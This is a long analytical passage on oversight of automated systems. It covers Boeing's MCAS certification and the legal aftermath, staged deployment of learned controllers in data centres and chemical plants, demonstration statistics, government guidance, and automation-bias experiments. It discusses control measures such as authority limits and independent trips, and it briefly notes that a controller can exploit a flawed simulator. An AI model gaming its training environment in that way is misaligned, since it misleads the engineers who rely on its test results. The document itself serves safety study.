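Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016, a year before certification, it extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. The largest single movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Christopher Hart, who chaired an international review of the certification, wrote that MCAS had gone from relatively benign to much more aggressive, and asked whether poor communication was one reason nobody dealt with the consequences.

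Some people at Boeing saw the danger. In 2015 one engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, in which MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to trim, another asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that a pilot who fought MCAS could over time end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, much as later happened on the Lion Air flight.

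Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of two managers who approved the March 2016 redesign. He told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had reacted badly to it in a simulator. He had relied on the advice of engineers, none of whom reported to him. This looks like a failure of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because Teal was responsible for approving a design he did not understand, and the engineers who had raised the right questions had no authority to change it.

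Investigators differ on how far Boeing reassessed the stronger version. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated it in a motion simulator and that Boeing concluded the severity of a malfunction had not changed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had not re-evaluated the system or analysed how single or multiple failures would affect it. Both accounts could be true if Boeing retested how a malfunction felt to pilots but did not re-examine what could cause one.

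### "Major" or "catastrophic"

Before the FAA approves an airliner, the manufacturer normally lists the ways each system could fail and classifies each failure by its effects. The class determines how rare the failure must be. By the usual figures, a "major" failure, which increases the crew's workload or reduces their control of the aircraft, is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure may occur at most once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which allowed a design that depended on one sensor.

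This classification was correct only if the pilots intervened. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls without exceptional skill or strength, immediately adjust the trim to remove the extra force on the controls, and follow the memorised emergency procedure. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them.

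A rough calculation shows how much depended on the assumptions. Suppose false activations happened as often as the limit for a major failure allows, once in 100,000 flight hours. If 1 crew in 100 failed to recover, which is the best rate HSE accepts for plant operators, there would be one crash every 10 million flight hours, a hundred times more than the limit for catastrophic failures allows. To stay within that limit, crews could fail only once in 10,000 activations. Airline pilots train more intensively for emergencies than plant operators do, but probably not enough to make them a hundred times more reliable. Boeing never had to defend such a figure, because the assessment assumed that crews would respond correctly and didn't estimate the probability. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had warned that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with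 a particular design.

Boeing tested the premise in a simplified form. In its simulator it moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. This gave them one problem with a fairly clear cause. Boeing did not simulate a false sensor reading, which would have produced several other effects at the same time. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages indicated that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit, so the crews had to work out which of several alarms mattered.

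Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a "runaway stabilizer", for which they had a memorised procedure. But MCAS pushed the nose down in bursts of about ten seconds, stopping when the pilots trimmed against it and starting again five seconds after they finished. A pilot could easily take this for a series of separate disturbances.

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to this condition within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, and no rule required it to. One slow reaction does not establish a typical response time, but it was a strong reason to test more pilots, particularly those who had never heard of MCAS.

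The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing, and then the makers of all other US-certified airliners, to redo any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. The new assessments were to account for every alarm that might accompany the failure. The NTSB also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses, and write those methods into its rules. It further asked the FAA to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then to require those systems.

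The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) collects the findings of an international team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. In his covering letter, Hart argues that designers should remove or reduce hazards through design rather than rely on the pilot as the primary safeguard. On that view, better tests of pilots would have been useful, but comparing the two sensors would have been more useful.

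### Missing from the manual

Within hours of the managers approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn until after the Lion Air crash that MCAS had become stronger. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

A manual can reasonably leave out a background function if pilots should respond to every runaway stabilizer in the same way, unless knowing the possible causes helps them recognize that the stabilizer is running away. The Joint Authorities Technical Review made this point and also found that the omission of MCAS affected the regulator. The FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of MCAS, so it could not judge whether they needed training on it.

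Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It was competing with the Airbus A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. Minutes of a June 2013 meeting record a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing trim function, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed with the plan.

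### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private parties. Under this arrangement, a unit of Boeing employees checked designs against the rules and approved them on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office supervised the unit and kept some approvals for itself, but it delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the MAX.

The case for delegation is that the people who understand an aircraft best work for the company that builds it. To repeat all their work, a regulator would need a comparable staff of specialists, probably recruited from the manufacturers. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate for this reason. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that, with adequate supervision, even extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe. Under this system, US airlines had only one passenger death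 in more than ten years.

The main objection to letting Boeing employees represent the FAA is that they judge the work of the company that pays and promotes them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in the MAX programme of such employees failing to represent the FAA's interests, but acknowledged that not all four broke FAA rules or guidance.

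The history of MCAS supports both sides of the argument over delegation. As its defenders would expect, these authorised employees had the expertise to spot problems. One was the engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015, and another was an engineer who raised concerns about faulty readings after the 2016 test flight. But colleagues discounted the concerns, and the committee found no sign that they reached the FAA. Delegation had left the FAA with too little knowledge to ask the right questions and discover the problems itself. Some engineers in its supervising office had limited experience of key technical aspects of the MAX, and Boeing's documents never presented MCAS as one complete function.

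Doing more of the work inside the FAA would not have fully solved the problem either. The committee describes cases, including one involving another Boeing model, in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with the company.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which restricted delegation but did not end it. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties. The FAA may not delegate the review of a safety assessment for critical design features of airliners until it has validated the assumptions about human behaviour itself.

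This last provision directly targets what went wrong with MCAS. Its value depends on the FAA having staff who can judge such assumptions, but the international review had found very few human-factors specialists among those who worked on certification at the agency.

### What the crews faced

The fault first appeared on 28 October 2018, after a Lion Air mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand, and landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches.

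A different crew flew the same aircraft the next morning without that information. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew trimmed against it each time but did not fully counter the last few activations, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had ordered airlines to tell pilots how a false sensor reading might affect the aircraft, and to instruct them to turn off the electric trim motor with the cutout switches and leave it off. This warning had reached the Ethiopian crew, who discussed the switches and apparently used them. But they had not trimmed the aircraft back to balance first, so they still had to pull hard on the controls to hold the nose up. The flight recorder shows brief electric trim movements half a minute before the crash, which suggests that someone had switched the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose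 down again.

Investigators agree more on this sequence of events than on how much the crews contributed to it. The committee stressed that three of the four pilots had thousands of hours on Boeing 737s (the Ethiopian first officer had 207). The NTSB said its 2019 recommendations dealt with the assumptions behind the approval and did not analyse the pilots' actions. Indonesia's final report, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. Most concerned the design, the missing information and the maintenance, but one was the crew's difficulty flying the aircraft, following checklists and communicating under that workload.

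In December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators attributed the second crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but objected that the Ethiopian report had neglected the crew's performance. It believed that a crew that followed the existing procedures could have recovered.

The NTSB may be right about that flight, but the safety assessment depended on ordinary crews succeeding almost every time. Of the three crews known to have faced the fault, only the one with an extra pilot in the cockpit landed safely.

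### Who answered for the deaths

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. It did not charge the company with causing the deaths or with designing a dangerous aircraft. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors put a charge on hold while the company meets certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million fine, $500 million for the victims' families, and compensation for airlines that had bought the aircraft.

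The only person to stand trial was Mark Forkner, a senior technical pilot at Boeing who had sent the FAA the email about removing MCAS from the manual. His lawyers argued that engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud. Boeing had admitted to a conspiracy, but no individual was convicted of it. This is legally consistent, because a company can accept responsibility by contract without the proof of knowledge and intent needed to convict a person. Such proof is hard to find when knowledge is as scattered as it was at Boeing. In Arizona, by contrast, prosecutors charged the test driver and not the company after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

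Prosecutors concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had breached its agreement with them by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the Department of Justice's case timeline, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024. In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement instead. Boeing agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion, and eTurboNews' *Families of Boeing 737 MAX Crash Victims File Emergency Appeal* puts the fine within that sum at $243.6 million and the payment to families at $444.5 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the company could choose its own compliance consultant and did not have to accept an independent monitor.

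O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He called the families' arguments against the deal compelling but ruled that a judge could not block a dismissal just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment. Forkner's acquittal made this a serious concern, but the dismissal meant that no jury would hear the evidence against the company.

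Thirty-one families asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to revive the case. Boeing's lawyer told the judges that more than 60 other families supported the 2025 agreement, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026). On 31 March 2026, three judges ruled against the 31 families in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), holding that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the agreement and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself.

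The families' complaint about the 2021 agreement was stronger, because a lower court had already found that prosecutors broke the law by negotiating it without consulting them. But the appeals judges held that Boeing's breach had ended the agreement, so there was nothing left to challenge. The same court had rejected the families' challenge as premature in 2023. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, protested in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court had first treated the challenge as too early and then as too late. The court declined to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

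In Bovens's terms, accountability was divided between forums. Congressional staff and accident investigators obtained most of the explanations but could not punish anyone. Prosecutors, who could punish, settled twice without a trial. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the Ethiopian crash, told Yamat that he saw no meaningful accountability without a trial (*Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*).

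Some families have had a public hearing in the civil courts, which are deciding how much Boeing owes them. The company has settled nearly all the claims, but a few have gone to a verdict. In November 2025, a jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a UN environmental worker. In May 2026, another jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of a passenger named Stumo, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family* (2026). The court had dismissed that family's claims for punitive damages against Boeing executives and suppliers, and their lawyers plan to appeal. In August 2026, RTHK's *US$29mn awarded to family of Boeing 737 MAX victim* (2026) reported a $29 million award to the family of Mick Ryan, whose widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had also led the failed attempt to reopen the criminal case.

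## Learned controllers in industrial plants: authority granted in stages

Companies that put learned controllers into industrial plants generally describe giving the controller a little authority, studying what it does, and then giving it more. Boeing did the opposite with MCAS. Late in the 737 MAX's development, it made the system about four times as strong without collecting the evidence that a stronger system needed. Granting authority in stages works only if somebody decides what must be proven at each stage, and the companies have published far more about energy savings than about those requirements.

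### How a learned controller chooses its actions

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Engineers first write a reward function, a formula that scores each moment of operation. For the water tank, the function might subtract one point for every centimetre between the actual level and 2 metres, and a tenth of a point for every percentage point the valve moves, to limit wear. At first the controller sets the valve more or less at random. After each simulated run, the training program adjusts the controller's internal numbers to make the settings that led to high total scores more likely in similar conditions. After thousands of runs, the result is a policy, a function that takes sensor readings and returns a valve setting.

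Other controllers search for actions using a model that engineers have trained on plant records to predict what an action will lead to. At each step, the controller uses the model to test many possible actions, rejects those whose predicted outcome breaks a limit, and carries out the best one left. With the tank at 1.9 metres, the model might predict that a 45% valve opening will bring the level to 1.93 metres in ten minutes, 60% to 2.01 metres and 90% to 2.2 metres. The controller would then pick 60%.

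Model-predictive control and reinforcement learning overlap. In *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) describe a Google controller that plans with a learned model, and they call it reinforcement learning.

A learned version of the tank's rule contains thousands of numbers. Each affects the response to almost every reading, and none corresponds to an instruction such as "open the valve when the level is low". Engineers therefore have to test such a controller by feeding it readings and checking its outputs. They cannot test every case, because 20 sensors with only ten possible values each can produce a hundred billion billion combinations.

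People can still read the reward function and should debate it, because it sets how much instability is acceptable for a given saving. But a controller trained on a sensible reward function may not learn a sensible policy.

### Google's data centres: from advice to direct control

If the cooling in a data centre fails, servers overheat and their services stop. That is serious but seldom deadly, so cooling was a fairly low-risk place to start using learned controllers. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings. Data-centre managers decided whether to follow them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). DeepMind claimed that the system cut the cooling bill by 40%.

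The push for direct control came partly from the staff. Operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and asked whether the savings were possible without it. By August 2018 the system was running the cooling in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how it works:

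1. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict energy use and temperature for different combinations of actions.
3. The program discards actions about which its predictions are too uncertain, and actions that break safety limits set by the operators.
4. From the rest, it picks the actions with the lowest predicted energy use and sends them to the data centre.
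5. The local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

The uncertainty check in step 3 is important because the model can wrongly predict that an action will use little energy. The program chooses among billions of possible actions, and a search that large tends to find these mistakes, which are most likely for settings the data centre has rarely used.

Step 5 limits the controller's authority, because the local system can refuse the cloud program's commands. Google also monitors the controller continuously for violations, keeps the cloud and the plant in constant contact, and switches to a neutral state if the controller breaks a limit. The older rule-based automation is the backup, the handover is gradual to avoid sudden changes, and operators can take over at any time. These measures protect against a bad calculation better than against bad data, since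 both checks may rely on the same faulty sensor.

Google reported an efficiency gain of 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later, less than the 40% claimed for the advisory system. Google had confined the controller to a narrower range of settings for safety, but the 30% and 40% figures may not share a baseline, so the gap between them is a poor measure of how much that restriction reduced the gain.

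Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data. Training on new data also changes the controller that the staff first tested, which is a good reason to keep the limits outside it, where training cannot change them. Google intended to widen those limits as the technology matured. Because Google owned the plant, built the controller and employed the operators, it could approve each step itself. Gamble and Gao mention no outside reviewer.

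*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public evidence fits predictive control equally well. It does count a later project with the equipment company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports that live trials in that project saved about 9% of energy at a university cooling plant and 13% in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The learned controller only chose targets for the existing controllers to follow, and it handed control back to them when it could find no safe action.

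### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The first chemical plant to let a reinforcement-learning controller operate its valves was apparently one in Yokkaichi, Japan. It belonged to JSR, whose synthetic rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. One of the plant's distillation columns purifies butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. Operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Conventional automation had failed at this task, mainly because changes in the weather kept disturbing the column.

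Yokogawa (2022), the control-system maker that supplied the learned controller, says that before the trial its engineers trained the controller on a simulator of the plant. They then ran it on past operating data, partly to see what it did when the data showed problems, and on live data, where veteran operators judged its instructions. For the next six months, operators entered its settings by hand if they agreed with them, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article produced with Yokogawa's support. When engineers could not explain the controller's behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit, they sent it back for more training.

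From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran the two valves for 35 days without a manual takeover or a batch below standard. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited the controller's actions, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown stayed in service.

Some of these barriers are more independent than others. Yokogawa's integrated control system runs many of the interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and the learned controller sends its commands through the same system. By HSE's reasoning, a fault in that system could disable both the interlocks and the controller. The separate emergency shutdown equipment is therefore the most important protection system.

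JSR evaluated the safety of the trial, and Japan's industry ministry subsidised it. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa agreed on formal adoption in March 2023, and neither company mentions approval by a regulator in its accounts of the project. The two managers who set up the project, one from each company, were clearly well qualified to assess the controller, but they were not outsiders. They already knew each other from a committee that had drafted the ministry's guidelines on judging the reliability of AI in plants.

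In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls getting several calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had the means to intervene but seem to have been unsure of their authority, which is another of the four conditions for effective oversight that EDPS adopted. A company that relies on a stop button should tell operators in advance that they can use it without asking permission.

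The companies report that the controller used about 40% less steam than manual operation. It has now run for more than four years, and Sakura reports no problems with the model. One employee rated its reliability at 100%. This good record may cover more than one version of the controller, and evidence about one version only partly applies to the next. Yokogawa (2023) lists as a benefit that the same model stayed in use after the plant was changed during a maintenance shutdown, but according to the later account, a new version started work after the shutdown in spring 2022.

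### Refineries and gas plants since 2023

Other companies have since given learned or AI-based controllers larger jobs. The oil company ENEOS and the software firm Preferred Networks have used an AI system to run a butadiene unit at the Kawasaki refinery continuously since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). In January 2024 they extended this to a crude oil distillation unit, where the system monitors 24 key factors using up to 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves at once. ENEOS (2024) claims that the system is steadier and more efficient than manual operation, but does not explain who approved the change or which protection systems can override the system.

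At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several of Yokogawa's learned controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with a solvent, amine. Yokogawa and the plant's owner, Aramco, commissioned the controllers after training them in a simulator and rolling them out in three phases. Yokogawa (2025) reports that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15% and electricity use by about 5%, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* adds that the plant's interlocks remained intact. Neither account makes clear how much of the interlock protection is separate from the control system.

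In January 2026 the petrochemical company Borouge, working with Honeywell, finished a trial of autonomous operation in live production in Abu Dhabi. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) gives the companies' estimates of possible gains, such as up to 20% higher efficiency. It does not identify an approving body or an independent protection system.

Many plants still use AI only for advice. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that Honeywell's software at a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas forecast five events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms, and operators decided what to do. The German chemical company Evonik Oxeno announced in November 2026 that its models were recommending settings at two sites. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports a 6% steam saving in one process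 and says automatic transfer of the settings to the plant is still in development.

Almost all of these results come from companies that sell or use the systems. The announcements omit how often operators rejected a recommendation and how often a protection system had to intervene, which an outsider would want to know to judge safety.

### What should justify each step

In the full sequence, a learned controller starts in simulation, then runs alongside the plant without authority, then gives advice, then is given control within narrow limits, and finally is given wider control. Each stage can reveal something the previous one could not.

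Engineers can use a simulator to test how a controller handles jammed valves and broken sensors without hurting anyone. Good results count only if the simulator behaves like the real plant, particularly during faults, because a controller trained in a flawed simulator may do well by exploiting the flaw. Engineers should therefore check the simulator against records of past upsets that they did not use to build it.

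When the controller runs alongside the plant, it receives live readings, and engineers record the commands it would have given. This exposes absurd commands and poor handling of messy data, but it cannot show how the plant would respond to the controller. If the controller would have opened a tank's valve to 60% and the operator opens it to 50%, the next reading reflects the operator's choice, so engineers can't learn whether the controller would have overshot and then corrected itself.

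The advisory stage fills this gap, because people carry out the controller's choices and the plant reacts to them. But the operators also filter out the worst choices, so a good production record under supervision doesn't show how often the controller would act dangerously on its own. The most valuable evidence is therefore the list of recommendations the operators refused, with their reasons. If they refuse 1 in 200 as dangerous, a controller that acts every 15 minutes would attempt a dangerous action about every two days without them.

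Before the controller acts alone, engineers should know the worst it can do. With an authority limit, they can calculate this without understanding the controller. Suppose that in the earlier solvent tank example, with the trip at 2.8 metres, each percentage point of valve opening beyond what users draw raises the level by 1 millimetre a minute. If users draw the equivalent of 35%, a controller that wrongly opens the valve fully will raise the level from 2 metres to the trip in about 12 minutes. If a simple device between the controller and the valve blocks any opening above 50%, the same error takes about 53 minutes, which gives an operator much more time to notice.

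The device will also block a correct action outside the limit, such as a 70% opening that the tank needs when demand rises. Engineers therefore need a fallback for conditions outside the limits, and they should test the handover on the real plant before they depend on it.

A controller given wider authority needs a new safety assessment even if its software hasn't changed. Raising the tank's limit from 50% to 80% cuts the time to the trip from 53 minutes to about 18, so a year of good operation under the old limit is little evidence of safety under the new one. At Fadhili, each additional controller also changed the conditions in which the others worked, which was another reason for caution.

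### How many successes are enough

The estimate of about 300 faultless closures for the Maeslant barrier comes from a short calculation that also applies to a learned controller. Here a demand is an occasion on which the controller has to act correctly to avoid danger. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100, the chance of one success is 0.99 and the chance of *n* successes in a row is 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no higher than 5%:

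0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The controller therefore needs 299 demands without a failure. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the claimed failure rate.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the number of demands needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 from 299 to 473. The calculation assumes that the demands are independent and typical of those the controller will meet later.

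That assumption is hard to satisfy. The 35-day trial at Yokkaichi contained 3,360 periods of 15 minutes, but most were probably much like the ones before them, so they are weaker evidence of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 than the same number of independent periods would be. Danger is also more likely during rare disturbances. If the trial included five sudden storms, a controller that failed in 45% of storms would have had about a 5% chance of handling all five without failing.

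Counting hours gives a similar result. Four years without a dangerous failure is about 35,000 hours, which supports a claim of no more than one such failure in 11,700 hours, or 16 months. Demonstrating the best rate HSE accepts for an ordinary controller, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, would take 34 years without such a failure.

The case for letting these controllers run therefore has to rest largely on the protection system. If an independent trip fails on 1 demand in 100, the Yokkaichi record would support a claim of no more than one accident in about 130 years. If the trip fails on only 1 demand in 1,000, this becomes 1,300 years. Engineers know the trip's parts and failure rates, so they can improve it far more easily than they can gather decades of evidence about the controller.

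### The joint guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) offers voluntary advice to companies that run such plants. It covers operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States.

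The agencies are firmest about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", mainly because these models can produce plausible but false answers. The guidance also notes that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different responses. This weakens any test, because a model that passes once may fail the next time on identical readings. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but a company using one as a trip would still need thousands of failure-free trials to support a demanding reliability claim.

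For other kinds of AI, the agencies advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. Companies should test on separate equipment first, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the plant. They should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation, keep operators practised in manual control, and log the AI's actions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell them from a person's. This advice fits the staged approach well, but the agencies require "sufficient testing" before production without defining "sufficient", and they acknowledge that international AI standards are still mostly designed for office computing.

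The agencies prefer plants to send data out to an AI system without giving it lasting access to the control network, since an attacker could use the same route in. An advisory system can work this way because a person can relay its advice to the plant. Google's design is hard to reconcile with this recommendation because a cloud program that sends commands every five minutes needs lasting access. A company that moves from advice to direct control may therefore also open a new path for attack.

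The agencies say that humans remain responsible for functional safety. They advise companies to agree before any incident on the duties of owners, suppliers and model developers, and to require vendors to disclose signs that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

### When many operators adopt AI

A company can follow every step above and still learn nothing about how its controller will interact with other companies' controllers. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined this problem using a simplified model of a power grid in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025).

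The players in the model are generators, which choose how much power to produce, and aggregators, which choose how much to take for their customers. Each pursues its own payoff, and all of them lose when supply and demand do not match. One player at a time may change its choice, which it makes partly at random. The probability of choosing action *a* is

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

where u(a) is the payoff from that action, T sets how strongly the player favours high payoffs, and the sum runs over all the actions the player can consider. With T equal to 1 and two actions worth 3 and 1, the player picks the better one 88% of the time. Mistakes are therefore uncommon but never impossible.

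The researchers gave some players one of four advantages that AI might bring: a wider range of options, more frequent decisions, more reliable communications, or a stronger preference for the best option. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds at each level of adoption. Only the wider range of options caused trouble. Players without AI could consider only small changes from their current position, while those with AI could consider any change. With three AI players of each type, the grid quickly reached a good state and mostly stayed there. With six or more of each type, more of the runs fell into a much worse state and did not recover.

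The collapses happened because an AI player could make an error too large for any single player to make up for. Players without AI made only small errors, which the next player could correct. When the researchers confined the AI players to small changes as well, the collapses stopped. The final score was then about −970,000, compared with −4.5 million in the bad state and around −15,000 in the best runs. Limiting the AI players' options prevented the worst outcome but sacrificed some performance, much like the narrower settings in Google's data centres.

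These results are suggestive at most. The "AI" in the model is a wider set of options with occasional random errors, and a real controller might make fewer large mistakes. The model omits overloaded lines and spreading blackouts, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier study it builds on. It represents players whose permitted corrections are too small, but not confusion, although RAND wrote in a popular summary that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves.

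The underlying concern is still reasonable, because a limit that is safe for one controller may not be safe when a dozen companies use similar controllers on the same grid. RAND recommends that power companies report any use of AI in the electricity system and that regulators provide test environments where companies can try it first. Without such reports, a regulator could not tell how many large, fast-moving controllers a grid already had when another company asked to connect one.

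## Experiments on people who supervise automatic systems

The companies that gave learned controllers authority in stages counted on their staff to refuse bad recommendations and take over if a controller failed. Boeing counted on pilots to react within seconds, and the Maeslant barrier may meet its legal limit only because a team can rescue a failed closure. Psychologists have tested people in this role for decades, mostly in simulators. People usually do better at routine work with automation, but worse when it fails.

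### The tasks that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, often with little help. Those remaining tasks include handling rare emergencies for which nobody could write a rule.

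An operator who sets the water tank's valve by hand every day learns how far to turn it and how long the level takes to respond. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators brought a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while beginners made it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has watched an automatic valve for years may control the tank like a beginner. When the level starts to swing, the veteran cannot easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. People also take over mainly after something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

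Knowledge of the process fades in the same way, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace it, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. She reported a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The same worry applies to the chemical plant at Yokkaichi. Veteran operators there judged the learned controller's instructions before it ran the valves, and their successors will have had less practice at running that column by hand.

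An operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation.

People are poorly suited to watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that companies install controllers that decide faster or better than people, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The operator cannot repeat the controller's calculations in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

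Bainbridge based this argument on earlier studies and experience with real plants, and did not test it in an experiment. Later researchers tested several parts of it.

### Accepting a wrong diagnosis

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving people advice that is right many times in a row and then wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, did this with 56 engineering students, who supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system ran by itself until one of nine faults occurred, such as a leaking valve. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the minute-long repair.

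The researchers assigned 14 students at random to each of four conditions:

- no software to help with faults;
- software that diagnosed the fault;
- software that diagnosed the fault and listed the actions to take;
- software that diagnosed the fault and, if the student agreed, carried out the actions itself.

During the main part of the experiment, the software diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The researchers had told the students that it was not perfect and warned them to check each diagnosis. Even so, 18 of the 42 students who had the software ordered the wrong repair. Of the 14 who worked without it, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The three kinds of software did not differ significantly on this measure.

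Eleven of the 18 students who missed the software's error had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The researchers could tell because students had to click on a reading to see it. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the software, whereas those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual. They seem to have looked at the evidence without taking it in, or to have discounted it.

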